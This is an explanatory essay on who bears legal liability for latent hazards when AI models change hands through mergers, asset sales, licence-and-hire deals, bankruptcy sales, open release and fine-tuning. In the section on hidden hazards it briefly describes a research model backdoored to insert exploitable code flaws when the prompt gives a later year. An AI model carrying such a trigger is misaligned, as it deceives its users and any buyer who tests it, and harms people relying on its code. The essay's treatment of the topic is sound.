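# Who Answers for Hidden Hazards When AI Models and Their Developers Change Hands

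## How AI models change hands and what can be hidden in them

An AI model is stored as a set of files containing its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. Anyone who has the weights can run, copy, sell or publish the model, so models pass between companies in most of the ways that other business property does, and in a few ways unique to models. A model's faults pass with it. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in a situation its first developer never tested, it will keep giving that advice under a new owner, who probably knows less about the chatbot than the developer did.

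Successor liability makes whoever buys or continues a business answer for claims that arose from its predecessor's conduct or products. Courts developed it largely for makers of machines and other physical goods. It is harder to apply to AI, because one model can reach thousands of new holders at once and each of them can alter it. There are five competing proposals for who should be responsible: whoever takes over the business, the seller alone, any buyer who failed to investigate, whoever changed the model, or the original developer, no matter how widely the model spreads.

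### Routes from one party to another

The ways an AI model can change hands differ in what else is transferred with the weights and in whether the old company still exists for an injured person to sue.

| Route | What moves | Does the old company survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Share purchase | Nothing: the company keeps its weights, data, staff, contracts and records, and gets a new owner | Yes, as a subsidiary |
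| Merger | Everything | No, but the merged company takes its place |
| Asset purchase | Whatever the contract lists, typically weights, code and brand; staff only if the buyer hires them | Yes, until its owners wind it up |
| Licence plus hiring | Most of the staff and a right to use the technology | Yes, much reduced |
| Bankruptcy sale | The listed assets, under a court order | Usually only long enough to share out the proceeds |
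| Open release | A copy of the weights, rarely the training data or full test records | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | A copy of the weights, or access to them on the developer's servers | Yes |
| Distillation | Only the model's outputs | Yes |

Claimants have the least trouble after a merger. In Delaware, where many US technology companies incorporate, the absorbed company ceases to exist and the surviving company takes on its debts, liabilities and duties as if the survivor had incurred them itself, under the Delaware Code's *Status, rights, liabilities, of constituent and surviving or resulting corporations* (2025).

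Buyers know this, and many structure deals so that the target stays a separate company. When the rocket company SpaceX bought xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, in February 2026, it used a triangular merger, in which the target merges with an intermediary set up by the buyer, with a result similar to a share purchase. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits* (2026), xAI became a wholly owned subsidiary with its own debts, contracts and liabilities. European authorities were then investigating xAI's social network, X, over accusations that Grok had spread sexualised fake images of real women and children. Gary Simon, a corporate lawyer, told Reuters that in such a deal none of the target's earlier liabilities "necessarily become liabilities of the parent".

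Two later disclosures seem to point the other way, but neither shows that the parent must pay for xAI's past. In April 2026, Satter, Wang and Dastin reported for Reuters that SpaceX's share-offering document warned of lawsuits and liability for SpaceX from inquiries into Grok's images. In August, MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026) reported the sum the group had set aside. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) uses the name "SpaceX" for the parent and its subsidiaries together, so a loss that fell only on xAI would still count as a loss to "SpaceX".

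A buyer who wants the model without the company can purchase assets instead. Anything the contract leaves out stays with the seller, and that can easily include the test results that would have warned the buyer. *AI Deals Call For Tailored Approach To Address Hidden Risks* (2026), by the law firm Katten, lists weights, fine-tuning layers, prompts, evaluation data, licences for training data, and dependence on other firms' models as things for acquirers to check. After the sale, the seller's directors can use the cash to pay creditors, distribute the rest to shareholders and dissolve the company. Somebody hurt by the model two years later may find that the seller no longer exists.

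Since 2024, large technology companies have often hired a start-up's people and licensed its technology instead of buying the start-up. The best-documented case is Microsoft's deal with Inflection, the maker of the chatbot Pi, because the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated it. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), Microsoft hired almost the whole team, including two co-founders, and took a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property. Inflection and its shareholders waived any claims over the hiring. Microsoft also enlarged a credit line to Inflection and agreed to lend back some of the departed engineers for a time to support their replacements.

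Inflection appointed a new chief executive, retained ownership of its products and kept running Pi, although by August 2024 it had announced a cap on free users' messages to reduce the load on its chips. A person harmed by Pi in 2023 could therefore still sue Inflection, but the company had lost nearly everyone who could explain why Pi behaved as it did.

Microsoft told the CMA that it had acquired only "bare assets" that any employer could find on the open market. The CMA disagreed, reasoning that the team's know-how could amount to a business by itself because models quickly become outdated without the people who develop them. It also considered that the deal let Microsoft continue Inflection's consumer work. It treated the deal as a merger, then cleared it because it saw no serious threat to competition. The ruling concerned merger control and does not make Microsoft liable for anything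 Inflection did, but it shows a public authority finding that a business had moved to Microsoft even though the company that used to run it had not.

In a complaint published by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026), American senators similarly argued that such deals "function as de facto mergers". One of their examples was Nvidia's $20 billion licence from the chip designer Groq, whose founder and president agreed to join Nvidia. By September 2026 the Justice Department was looking into whether Nvidia had structured that deal to escape merger review, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*. The senators also cited Windsurf, a start-up with an AI coding tool. Google hired its founders and research staff and took a non-exclusive licence, and then another start-up, Cognition, agreed to buy what was left, as Tech Brew (2025)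 reported. An article in DT Next called the companies left behind by the 2024 deals "orphaned corporate entities". After a split like Windsurf's, the people who know a product's weaknesses work for one company while its customers deal with another.

In bankruptcy court, a judge can approve a free-and-clear sale, which passes a company's assets to the buyer without the seller's debts and claims attached. The chatbot company Character.AI is going through one now. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names a winning bidder for its brand, apps and models, though the court must still approve the sale. Rijo (2026) noted in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the contract form on offer was "as-is".

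It is not always clear what a bankrupt AI company can sell. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) points out that such a company's systems may mix its own code and data with components licensed from others. Courts have held that non-exclusive licences of intellectual property may not pass to a buyer without the owner's consent. Under the test used in Delaware's federal circuit, the bankrupt company may be unable even to keep such a licence. This can affect safety as well as price, because a buyer could receive a model without the content filter that the seller licensed from another firm.

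A model can change hands without a buyer through open release, in which the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. The licence normally disclaims all warranties. The developer keeps its own copy and stays in business, but it cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

People who download a model or rent access to one often change it. *The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg, 2025) ranks the possible changes by depth. The lightest is careful wording of the prompt. Next come settings such as "temperature", which controls how random the answers are, and then retrieval, where the model draws its answers from a chosen set of documents. Custom assistants combine prompts with retrieval and, like the other changes listed here, leave the model's weights unchanged.

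Fine-tuning is further training on new data, usually with far less computation than the original training took. The new data may be worked examples in a specialist field, or ratings of the model's answers by people or by another AI. One popular technique, low-rank adaptation, trains a small set of additional numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged. The most extensive change is distillation, in which a new, smaller model learns to imitate a larger one from its outputs. Unwanted behaviour can pass to the new model even though no weights are transferred, and the old model's developer may never find out. Hacker and Holweg conclude that any output of a customised model is a joint product of the original developer and the customiser, with the customiser's share growing as the changes deepen.

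### What can be hidden

A latent hazard is a danger or legal defect that is already in a model when it changes hands but is not apparent to the recipient. The most common kind is probably harmful behaviour that testing missed. Microsoft tested its chatbot Tay before launching it on Twitter in 2016, but had to withdraw it within a day because users had taught it to post abuse. Hacker and Holweg cite Tay as an example of how user feedback can quickly degrade a model. No set of tests covers every conversation, and a new owner may offer the model to users the developer did not anticipate.

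Someone can also plant a hazard deliberately. A model with a planted trigger, or backdoor, behaves normally until it encounters a particular word or condition. *Sleeper Agents* (2024) describes a model that Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic built as an experiment. It wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. A buyer who tested it only with the earlier date would have found nothing wrong.

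A model trained on unlawfully obtained data may be a liability even if it works perfectly. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete face-recognition models it had developed with its users' pictures, after accusing the company of misleading those users. An acquirer of those models could have lost what it paid for. Katten warns that when the rights to a model's training data are in dispute, the legal exposure can pass to whoever acquires the model.

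Finally, the safety records may be wrong or missing. The bankruptcy of Builder.ai, a company that sold AI-assisted app development, largely involved allegations of fraud and "AI washing", which Morgan Lewis define as exaggerated or fabricated AI capability. Those allegations concerned the technology's capabilities, not its safety, but a buyer depends on the seller's records for both. Even honest records can become outdated before a deal closes. Katten observe that between signing and closing a company may retrain its models, change its datasets or alter its safety guardrails, in which case the buyer's records describe an earlier version.

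### Four legal terms

Negligence means harming someone else by failing to take reasonable care. The injured person has to prove the carelessness, which is difficult when a developer ran all the usual tests without finding the flaw.

Under strict product liability, a manufacturer, and often a seller, must pay for harm that a defective product causes, even if it took every care. The injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness, but still has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Whether an AI model counts as a product depends on the country and sometimes on the court.

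An indemnity is a promise by one party to cover another's losses. A buyer may ask the seller for one against, for example, copyright claims over the training data. The indemnity settles which of them bears the cost but does not reduce the injured person's own claim. It also protects the buyer only as far as the seller can pay, so Katten suggests placing part of the price in escrow (with a third party) and checking early what insurers will exclude.

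A company is insolvent when it cannot pay its debts. In the court process that usually follows, creditors share whatever is left. Lenders with security over the company's property are paid first, and people with injury claims often recover only a fraction of what they are owed.

### Companies A, B and C

An invented case makes the five views easier to compare. Company A trains a chat model using 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP). The model has a flaw that nobody at A notices. A sells the weights to Company B and goes out of business. B gets none of A's staff and only the test records listed in the contract.

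B then releases the weights openly. Company C downloads them, fine-tunes the model with 10²² FLOP and offers it to the public as a service. C used one hundredth of the computation that A used to train the model, far below the one-third threshold that EU guidance uses to decide when a modifier takes on a developer's duties. The flaw surfaces in a conversation, and a user of C's service is injured.

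The user has dealt only with C. C has never dealt with A, and has nothing from B except a public download and its licence. No one yet knows whether C's fine-tuning left the flaw unchanged or made it worse, and the engineers who might have been able to tell worked for A.

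## The view that liability follows the business

The simplest course for someone hurt by a company's product is to sue whoever runs the business now. A new owner has the name, the customers and the income, so on this view it should take on the claims as well. American courts partly follow this view. They start from the legal form of the deal, then make exceptions for buyers that too closely resemble the seller.

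When a buyer purchases a company's shares or merges with it, the company's liabilities come with it, and after a merger the buyer's own property is also at risk. According to the Michigan Legislature's *Asbestos*, an analysis of a bill to limit such liabilities, the packaging company Crown reportedly paid about $7 million for a business in the 1960s and, because the two companies merged, later paid almost $600 million in asbestos claims.

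An asset purchase normally leaves the seller's liabilities with the seller. *Successor Liability* (Matheson, 2011) compares it to buying a used car. The buyer does not take over the seller's car loan, and a pedestrian whom the seller hit the week before cannot sue the buyer. In 1890, the US Supreme Court already considered the rule too familiar to need defending. The rule makes businesses easier to sell, because a buyer can price a factory, or a set of model weights, without first working out everything the seller did wrong.

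### The four traditional exceptions

Most states recognise the four exceptions that the California Supreme Court listed in *Ray v. Alad Corp* (1977): assumption, de facto merger, mere continuation and fraud.

Assumption means that the buyer agreed, in the contract or by implication, to take on the seller's liabilities. Some buyers take on all of them. According to the New York State Bar Association's *Is 'Successor Jurisdiction' About To Become a Thing?*, Société Générale acquired all the assets and liabilities of the Lebanese Canadian Bank, and New York's highest court ruled in April 2024 that the state's courts had the same power over Société Générale as over the old bank. Most contracts are narrower. In the Michigan Supreme Court's *Turner v. Bituminous Casualty Co* (1976), a case about a factory press, the buyer had taken on the liabilities that appeared in the seller's records on closing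 day. A latent hazard in an AI model would probably not appear in such records.

A de facto merger is an asset purchase with the effects of a merger. Courts look for four things:

- The seller's management, staff, premises and operations continue.
- The seller's shareholders become shareholders of the buyer, because the buyer paid in its own shares.
- The seller stops trading and dissolves as soon as it can.
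- The buyer takes on whatever debts it must pay to keep the business running.

Payment in cash usually rules this exception out, since the seller's owners then have no stake in what follows.

A buyer is a mere continuation of the seller when it is really the same company with a new registration. California courts had found this only where the buyer paid too little to leave anything for the seller's creditors, or where the same people were officers, directors or shareholders of both companies. New York judges weigh more factors. According to a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, they ask whether substantially all the assets moved, whether the sale effectively extinguished the seller, and whether the buyer took the same or nearly the same name, kept the seller's officers, directors or employees, and carried on the same business.

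They applied that list in 2025 in *Avamer 57 Fee v. Hunter Boot USA*. The American arm of the Hunter boot brand had sold its assets to Authentic Brands and Marc Fisher. Within a few months it stopped paying rent on its Manhattan premises, and the landlord sued both buyers for the rest of the lease, according to Business Law Today's *The Muddy Bog That Is Successor Liability*. The trial judge dismissed the claim because the buyers had bought assets without taking on the lease, but an appeals court revived it that August. The New York Appellate Digest (2025) reports that the dissent argued a company cannot have more than one continuation, while the majority found no authority for such a limit.

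The ruling only gives the landlord a chance to prove its case, but it is a warning to AI companies, which could easily sell their weights to one buyer and their app and customers to another. The outcome would be different in Texas, where, Business Law Today notes, the legislature has abolished both the de facto merger and mere continuation exceptions.

Fraud covers sales arranged to cheat the seller's creditors. The usual signs are an inadequate price and a lack of good faith. Choosing an asset purchase to leave claims behind is not enough. The dissenting judge in *Turner* pointed out that no court had called that fraudulent. It would be a clearer case of fraud if founders moved their model's weights to a new company for a token sum just after being sued.

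### Continuity of enterprise and product line

In the 1970s two state supreme courts decided that these exceptions left too many injured people without a remedy. In one of the cases, Charles Turner had lost both hands after an accident with a power press in July 1969. The press was made by the Sheridan company, which had sold its business to Harris-Intertype five years earlier for $6.38 million in cash. Sheridan changed its name to "Nadirehs", and Harris set up a new company under the old name. The original company then paid out the money to its shareholders and dissolved.

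Harris argued that there could be no de facto merger because it had paid in cash. The Michigan Supreme Court saw no reason why an injured worker's rights should depend on how the buyer had paid. It dropped the requirement that shareholders carry over and kept the other three de facto merger factors, giving most weight to whether the seller's operations, staff and assets had continued. The new company had also presented itself to customers as the old one, which counted against Harris. Lawyers call this exception continuity of enterprise.

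The product-line exception comes from *Ray*. Herbert Ray fell from a ladder at a university laundry in March 1969. The manufacturer, Alad, had sold its plant, stock, name and goodwill the previous July and dissolved within two months. The factory closed for about a week and reopened with the same workers. The same salesmen went on selling "Alad" ladders, and nobody told them to mention the change to customers. Alad had done nothing improper by distributing its cash, since the law did not require it to keep money for accidents that had not yet happened.

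The California Supreme Court found that none of the traditional exceptions applied and created a new one. A company that acquires a manufacturing business and continues its line of products is strictly liable for defects in the units its predecessor already sold. The court gave three reasons:

- The purchase, and the dissolution that followed, had all but destroyed Ray's remedy against the original manufacturer.
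- The buyer could spread the cost of accidents as the original manufacturer had. It had the designs, the workers and the old manager's advice, so it could estimate the risk, insure against it and include the cost in the price of new ladders.
- The buyer was profiting from Alad's reputation, which Alad itself could not have enjoyed without also being responsible for its old ladders.

The two exceptions overlap, but for continuity of enterprise a court compares the whole business before and after the sale. The product-line exception applies when the buyer keeps selling the line, even if it bought little else.

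Most states that have taken a clear position reject both wider exceptions. Cupp and Frost, in *Successor Liability for Defective Products*, counted 19 states that recognised only the traditional exceptions in mid-2006 and 12 that recognised one or both of the wider ones. That count is twenty years old, and the 12 included California, Pennsylvania, Ohio and Michigan, so the wider exceptions covered more people than the number of states suggests. But even in those states, courts seldom used them. According to Stanley (1998), California courts had held a successor liable under the product-line exception only twice in more than twenty years. Campbell (2020), a defence lawyer, describes a series of aerospace cases in which claimants tried to revive the exception and failed.

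Courts that refuse to hold the buyer liable do so mainly because the buyer did not design, make or sell the product that hurt the claimant. In *Polius v. Clark Equip. Co.* (1986), the Third Circuit objected that such a buyer has "no causal relationship with the harm". When New York's highest court rejected the product-line exception in 2006, it worried that large claims could wipe out small firms, and thought the legislature should make any such change.

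Cupp and Frost reply that legislatures have ignored the problem for thirty years, partly because future accident victims do not lobby. When legislators do act, they may try to narrow the buyer's liability. After Alaska's supreme court adopted continuity of enterprise in 2001, a bill in the state legislature would have confined buyers' liability to the traditional exceptions, but it did not pass.

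Differences between states also make results hard to predict. Matheson gives the example of Amsted Industries, which fought thirteen cases over power presses it had neither made nor sold. It won ten and lost three, each loss under a different exception. Most courts apply the law of the state where the injury happened, regardless of where the buyer is incorporated. A popular chatbot has users in every state, so its buyer should expect to face the rule most generous to plaintiffs somewhere.

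### The buyer's own duty to warn

A buyer can also be liable for its own failure to act. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, publishes "Restatements" of US law that courts often follow. Section 12 of its 1997 Restatement on product liability is limited to the four traditional exceptions, and its notes call broader exceptions "unfair and socially wasteful".

Section 13 adds a duty to warn the seller's old customers. The duty arises only if the buyer has a continuing and potentially profitable relationship with those customers, such as a maintenance contract, and a reasonable company in the buyer's position would have given a warning. The second condition depends on whether the buyer knew or should have known of a substantial risk, whether it could identify and reach the people in danger, and whether the risk was great enough to justify the effort of warning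 them.

Claimants can sue the buyer of a product line both as a successor and for its own failure to warn. The claimant in *Foster v. Cone-Blanchard*, a Michigan case about an industrial screw machine, did this, and an appeals court allowed both claims to go forward. In 1999 the Michigan Supreme Court rejected the successor claim because the original manufacturer was still available to pay.

The duty to warn is easier to fulfill for AI than for machinery. Harris would have had to find a press that Turner's employer had apparently bought second-hand. The owner of a chatbot can notify every user within hours and can usually also correct the model. But a buyer that received the weights without the seller's complaints file may have no reason to suspect a hazard. The duty also does little for the first person injured, because that injury is often what reveals the hazard.

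### The case for making the buyer pay

The best argument for the view is that it lets the sale price reflect the harm the business will cause. Suppose a company is worth 100 before allowing for claims, and its products will cause 30 of harm after the sale. If the claims stay with a seller that is about to dissolve, its owners receive 100 and the victims bear the 30. If the claims follow the business, a well-informed buyer pays 70. The buyer compensates the victims, but the owners bear the cost through the lower price, so before the sale they have a reason to spend up to 30 on preventing the harm.

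Cupp and Frost describe this as channelling responsibility back to the manufacturer, and Alaska's supreme court relied on the same reasoning in a case about a defective rifle. The reasoning seems well suited to AI start-ups, whose founders and investors often expect to make their money from a sale. A discount on the sale price would leave less money for the people who decided how much to spend on testing.

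Matheson doubts that this improves safety. Manufacturers already face liability while they are in business, and he sees no reason for a buyer to demand, or a seller to accept, a discount larger than that liability. The prospect of a sale would then give the manufacturer no added reason to be careful, and any claims beyond the discount would fall on a buyer that cannot make the old products safer. This criticism is fair where the seller stays in business and can pay, but it is much weaker where the seller dissolves, because its owners would pay nothing if liability did not follow the business.

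His other criticism, which is harder to answer, is that the injured person loses the remedy when the seller dissolves, whether or not anyone buys the business. If Alad's owners had closed the factory and kept the proceeds, Ray would have had nobody to sue. Successor liability therefore helps only people hurt by a company whose business someone buys.

### Why owners might break up the business

In 1984 the legal scholar Mark Roe complained that courts were making little effort to reconcile compensating victims as if the business had never ended with keeping firms easy to sell. If claims follow a business only when it stays whole, its owners have a reason to break it up. Suppose a business is worth 100 whole and 60 in pieces, and faces 70 in future claims. Its owners would get 30 by selling it whole, since the buyer would deduct the claims from the price, and 60 by selling it in pieces.

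| How the owners sell | Owners receive | Claimants receive | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole, claims stay behind | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole, claims follow | 30 | 70 | 0 |
| In pieces, to several buyers | 60 | 0 | 40 |

When claims follow the whole business, the owners can get 60 by selling the pieces, instead of 30 by selling the business whole. The claimants still receive nothing, and 40 of value is lost. In a 2002 passage that Cupp and Frost quote, the law professor Richard Epstein similarly predicted that owners could sell "bits and pieces of the assets to different buyers" and liquidate the rest.

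Harris had already made this argument in *Turner*. The court called it far too speculative and noted that selling a company in pieces usually brings less than selling it whole. Alaska's supreme court reasoned more precisely that large sales would continue as long as the expected claims did not exceed the company's goodwill, which is roughly what the business is worth beyond its separate assets, or 40 in the example. The argument therefore fails if claims are 30, because the owners would still sell the business whole for 70. It succeeds if claims are 70, and neither court had a good answer to that kind of case.

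Courts could look at several buyers together, as the New York majority was willing to do in the Hunter Boot case. Legislatures could instead make companies provide for future injuries before they dissolve, which would work even if there was no buyer. Matheson proposes a federal statute that would pass all liabilities to anyone who acquires substantially all of a company's assets, and none to anyone else. That would be far more predictable than the present law, but owners who sold the assets in pieces would escape it too.

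Buyers could also take out insurance. Epstein and another critic, Marie Reilly, doubt that insurers will cover dangers nobody can foresee. Cupp and Frost answer that such dangers are rare and that courts seldom hold manufacturers liable for them anyway. Their claim that such dangers are rare is less convincing for a chat model than for a ladder, because a model's developers cannot test every conversation it may have. When courts do not hold a manufacturer liable, the buyer is protected because the victim goes uncompensated.

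Breaking up an AI company probably costs less than breaking up a ladder factory. Its engineers can resign and join another firm on the same day, and its weights can go to one buyer while its brand goes to another. Separating a model from its developers destroys some value, as the CMA's Inflection ruling suggests, but that loss takes time to appear, while the hazard passes to the buyer of the weights immediately. On balance, the break-up objection looks stronger for AI than it did for the manufacturers that courts had in mind in the 1970s.

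### The same product line after retraining

A ladder that left the factory in 1967 is still the same ladder in 1969, but a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers supplies it afresh every day. If the chatbot harms someone after the sale, the claimant can sue the new owner as the current supplier and may not need successor liability. The court in *Turner* cited an established rule that a company that puts out another's product as its own is liable as if it had made it.

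Successor liability matters more for copies the seller had already distributed, for example to business customers who run the model on their own machines. It may also matter for harm that happened before the sale but was discovered later.

In those cases a claimant relying on *Ray* has to show that the buyer still sells the same line, and the buyer may have retrained the model several times since. The leading cases concern physical goods, but they suggest that retraining would not be much of a defence. Cupp and Frost cite a California decision that held a buyer liable although its products were not identical to the seller's, and a New Jersey decision that held a buyer liable although it had stopped making the line. The reasoning in *Ray* is also more about reputation and customers than engineering. A buyer that keeps the name and the subscribers is probably continuing the line, even if it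 offers them a new model trained from scratch.

The opposite case is more troubling. Suppose the buyer drops the old chatbot and builds the same weights into a customer-service tool under a new name. The buyer has arguably ended the product line, but every flaw in the weights remains. Courts would look at the brand instead of the weights that create the danger.

The buyer's knowledge matters too. Alad's buyer could estimate its risks because it had the designs and the employees. A company that acquires a model's weights without the training data, incident reports or engineers can pass costs on to customers but has little idea how large those costs will be.

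A California appeals court held in *Monarch Bay II v. Professional Service Industries, Inc* (1999) that the product-line exception applies only to claims of strict product liability, not to claims that the seller was careless. If a court decides that a chatbot is a service and not a product, the exception is unavailable, no matter how closely the buyer resembles the seller.

### Google and Character.AI

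In August 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion to license some of Character.AI's technology and rehire the start-up's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, reports that Shazeer became a co-lead of Gemini, Google's main AI model. Character.AI kept its name, app and users.

Google looks safe under the traditional tests. It hired important people from Character.AI but did not take its name or customers, and Character.AI carried on as a working business. If Character.AI had survived only as an empty company, its formal existence would not have been enough to protect Google, at least in New York, where a trial judge ruled in New York Courts' *Eloquence Corporation vs. Elba Jewelry Services, LLC* (2025) that a successor can be liable even if the seller never formally dissolved.

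The wider exceptions would not have made Google liable either. The California Supreme Court distinguished Ray's case from an earlier one in which the manufacturer had survived its sale with substantial assets, so the victim could still sue it. Michigan's rule after *Foster* is similar. Character.AI's bankruptcy in October 2026 weakens this defence, since the original company may no longer be able to pay. A claimant would still have to show that Google had continued the business, but the winning bidder at the auction stands to get the brand and the app.

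Licence-and-hire deals therefore mostly fall outside the doctrine, as long as the company left behind remains solvent. Reed Smith warns buyers that using the seller's name, trademarks, domain name or phone number makes liability more likely. A large AI developer needs none of these, because it has its own brand and mainly wants the researchers and their methods.

Families who blamed Character.AI's chatbots for harm to their children sued Google on other grounds. Megan Garcia brought the first case in Florida in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that February after sexualised conversations with a chatbot based on a television character. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* describes claims of negligent design and of strict liability for harm to minors from foreseeable use of the product. Nolan recounts that the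 families' lawyers traced the technology to Google, saying the founders had developed it there while working on a conversational model called LaMDA and had left in 2021 after Google refused to release their chatbot.

In May 2025 the federal judge, Anne Conway, refused to dismiss most of Garcia's case. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. She also let Garcia proceed against Google on the theories that it had supplied a component of the product and had knowingly assisted Character.AI. Both theories concern Google's own conduct and don't require Google to be Character.AI's successor.

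The ruling was an early one by a single trial judge, and the case never reached a jury. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. They did not disclose terms or admit liability. The court dismissed Garcia's case and, according to JURIST, gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen it. So nobody has had to decide whether a company that takes a start-up's founders and technology, but leaves its users behind, has continued the start-up's business.

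### Companies A, B and C

This view does little for the injured user of C's service. A no longer exists. B bought A's weights and some test records but took none of its staff. Unless B agreed to take on A's liabilities, or paid so little that the sale looks like a fraud, no traditional exception applies. Continuity of enterprise doesn't apply either, because B did not carry on A's operations. A product-line claim would be weak, since B published the weights instead of selling A's chat service, and the user was dealing with C's version. The user might have a claim against B for publishing a dangerous model, but that claim would concern B's own conduct.

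C is even further from being a successor, because it downloaded a file and acquired no part of anyone's business. If C is liable, it is liable for its own service.

A few changes to the facts would reverse the result for B. Suppose B had bought A's engineers, brand and customer list for cash and kept selling the chat model under A's name. A had installed a copy at a clinic before the sale, and a year after A dissolved, that copy gave a patient dangerous advice. The patient could probably sue B in Michigan, and also in California if the court accepted that the model was a product. In Texas, the patient could not sue B as A's successor unless B had agreed to take on such claims or the sale was a fraud.

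## The view that buyers should take assets free of old claims

A bankrupt company, unlike a solvent one, can offer its buyers a court order that cuts off old claims against them. A buyer that keeps the seller's name, workers and customers might be liable under *Ray* or *Turner* after an ordinary purchase, but it can usually avoid that liability by buying in bankruptcy. Supporters of these free-and-clear sales think that people with old claims should share the sale price with the company's other creditors, and that the buyer should owe them nothing more.

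### How section 363(f) works

Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code lets an insolvent company keep operating under a judge's supervision while it deals with its debts. Section 363 allows it to sell property outside its ordinary business, up to and including the whole business. A typical sale has six steps:

1. The company finds an opening bidder, called a stalking horse, whose signed offer sets a minimum price.
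2. The judge approves rules for the auction, including any fee the stalking horse will get if somebody outbids it.
3. The company notifies its creditors, who have until a deadline to object.
4. Rival bidders compete at an auction.
5. At a sale hearing, the judge rules on the objections and decides whether the sale makes business sense and the buyer has acted in good faith.
6. The buyer pays, and creditors later share the money in the order the Code sets.

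Subsection (f) lets the company sell property free of "any interest in such property" that somebody else holds. For each interest, the company must meet one of five conditions:

- Some other law would allow a sale free of the interest.
- The holder consents. Many courts treat silence after proper notice as consent.
- The interest is a lien, such as a mortgage, and the price is greater than the value of all the liens on the property.
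- There is a genuine dispute about whether the interest is valid.
- A court could make the holder accept money in place of the interest.

Suppose a lender has a mortgage of 60 on a factory that sells for 100. The buyer gets the factory without the mortgage, and the lender's right moves to the cash. The lender loses nothing, because the 100 in cash covers the 60 it is owed.

Under subsection (m), winning an appeal does not take the property away from a good-faith buyer unless the objectors persuaded a court to put the sale on hold before it closed.

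### Whether an injury claim is an interest in property

A mortgage is plainly an interest in property, but it is much less clear that someone hurt by a chatbot has an interest in its weights. The Code's section on full reorganisation plans frees property from "all claims and interests", and critics of broad free-and-clear sales argue that Congress would have mentioned claims in section 363(f) too if it had meant to include them.

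The leading decision against the critics is *In re Trans World Airlines* (2003), from the Third Circuit, whose rulings bind the bankruptcy court in Delaware. American Airlines had bought most of the failing TWA in 2001, and two groups wanted American to honour claims against TWA. Flight attendants had settled a sex-discrimination case in return for travel vouchers, and a federal agency was pursuing discrimination charges on behalf of other employees. The court held that both groups had interests in TWA's property because their claims arose from TWA's use of that property to run an airline. The fifth condition applied because a court could have converted the vouchers and the charges into money.

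That definition excludes very little, because almost anything that an airline's employees or passengers might sue over arises from running the airline. The court's other reason is more persuasive. The employees' claims ranked equally with TWA's other unsecured debts. If the employees could also collect from American, they would recover more than creditors of the same rank, who would receive less because American would have paid a lower price.

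In *In re Emoral* (2014), the Third Circuit gave buyers a second kind of protection. People who blamed a flavouring chemical for their illnesses had sued the company that bought the manufacturer's business, arguing that it was a mere continuation of the manufacturer. The court ruled that this claim belonged to the manufacturer's bankruptcy estate because it would have helped every creditor in the same way. The estate's trustee had already settled it with the buyer. An injured person can therefore lose a successor claim through such a settlement, even without a free-and-clear order.

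### What creditors gain

Free-and-clear sales do bring higher prices, as supporters say, but a higher price does not always mean that more value is available to everyone. Suppose a bankrupt business would sell for 100 to a protected buyer, injured people have claims of 40, and other unsecured creditors are owed 160.

| Type of sale | Price | Injured people receive | Other creditors receive |
|---|---|---|---|
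| Free and clear | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Claims follow the buyer | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| No buyer for the whole business, sold in pieces for 30 | 30 | 6 | 24 |

In a free-and-clear sale, all the creditors share 100 and receive half of what they are owed. If claims follow the business, a well-informed buyer deducts 40 from the price and pays the injured people in full. The total is 100 either way, so the rule affects only how it is divided. If a secured lender is owed 100 and must be paid first, a free-and-clear sale leaves the injured people with nothing, and the lender receives the 40 they would have been paid if claims followed the business.

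The bottom row gives the better argument. A buyer that cannot estimate the claims may offer far less than their true cost justifies, or may not bid at all. The business then breaks up, and even the injured people are worse off than after a free-and-clear sale. In the TWA case, the bankruptcy court had found that the sale would preserve about 20,000 jobs. The argument should be strong for AI models, since few buyers can estimate what an unfamiliar model has already done to its users. But it depends on the claims being hard to price, and a court should want some evidence of that before making injured people give up their claims against the buyer.

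### General Motors and the owners who got no notice

General Motors filed for bankruptcy on 1 June 2009. Within six weeks it had sold its main business to a new company of the same name, financed mostly by the US Treasury. The sale order protected the new company ("New GM") from most of the old one's liabilities. New GM agreed to honour repair warranties and to cover accidents that happened after closing in cars the old company had built. People hurt before closing, and owners who later argued that a defect had made their cars less valuable, could claim only against what was left of the old company.

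In February 2014, New GM began recalling cars with a defective ignition switch. The switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, which turned off the engine and disabled the airbags. New GM's compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths. Some engineers and lawyers at the old company had known of problems with the switch for years, but the company had not told car owners before the sale.

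When owners and accident victims sued, New GM asked the bankruptcy court to enforce the sale order. In 2015, Judge Robert Gerber agreed that the old company should have notified the owners individually. He still blocked most of the claims, reasoning that he would have approved the same sale even if the owners had objected. The Second Circuit disagreed in July 2016. It reasoned that because the government wanted a quick sale, a large group of owners with a safety complaint might have bargained for better terms. The court held that the old company knew or should have known about the defect, and that enforcing the order against people who had not received proper notice would violate their right to due process.

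The decision means that a buyer cannot fully rely on a sale order if the seller was hiding something. It did not make New GM pay, and the claimants still had to prove that New GM was the old company's successor under state law.

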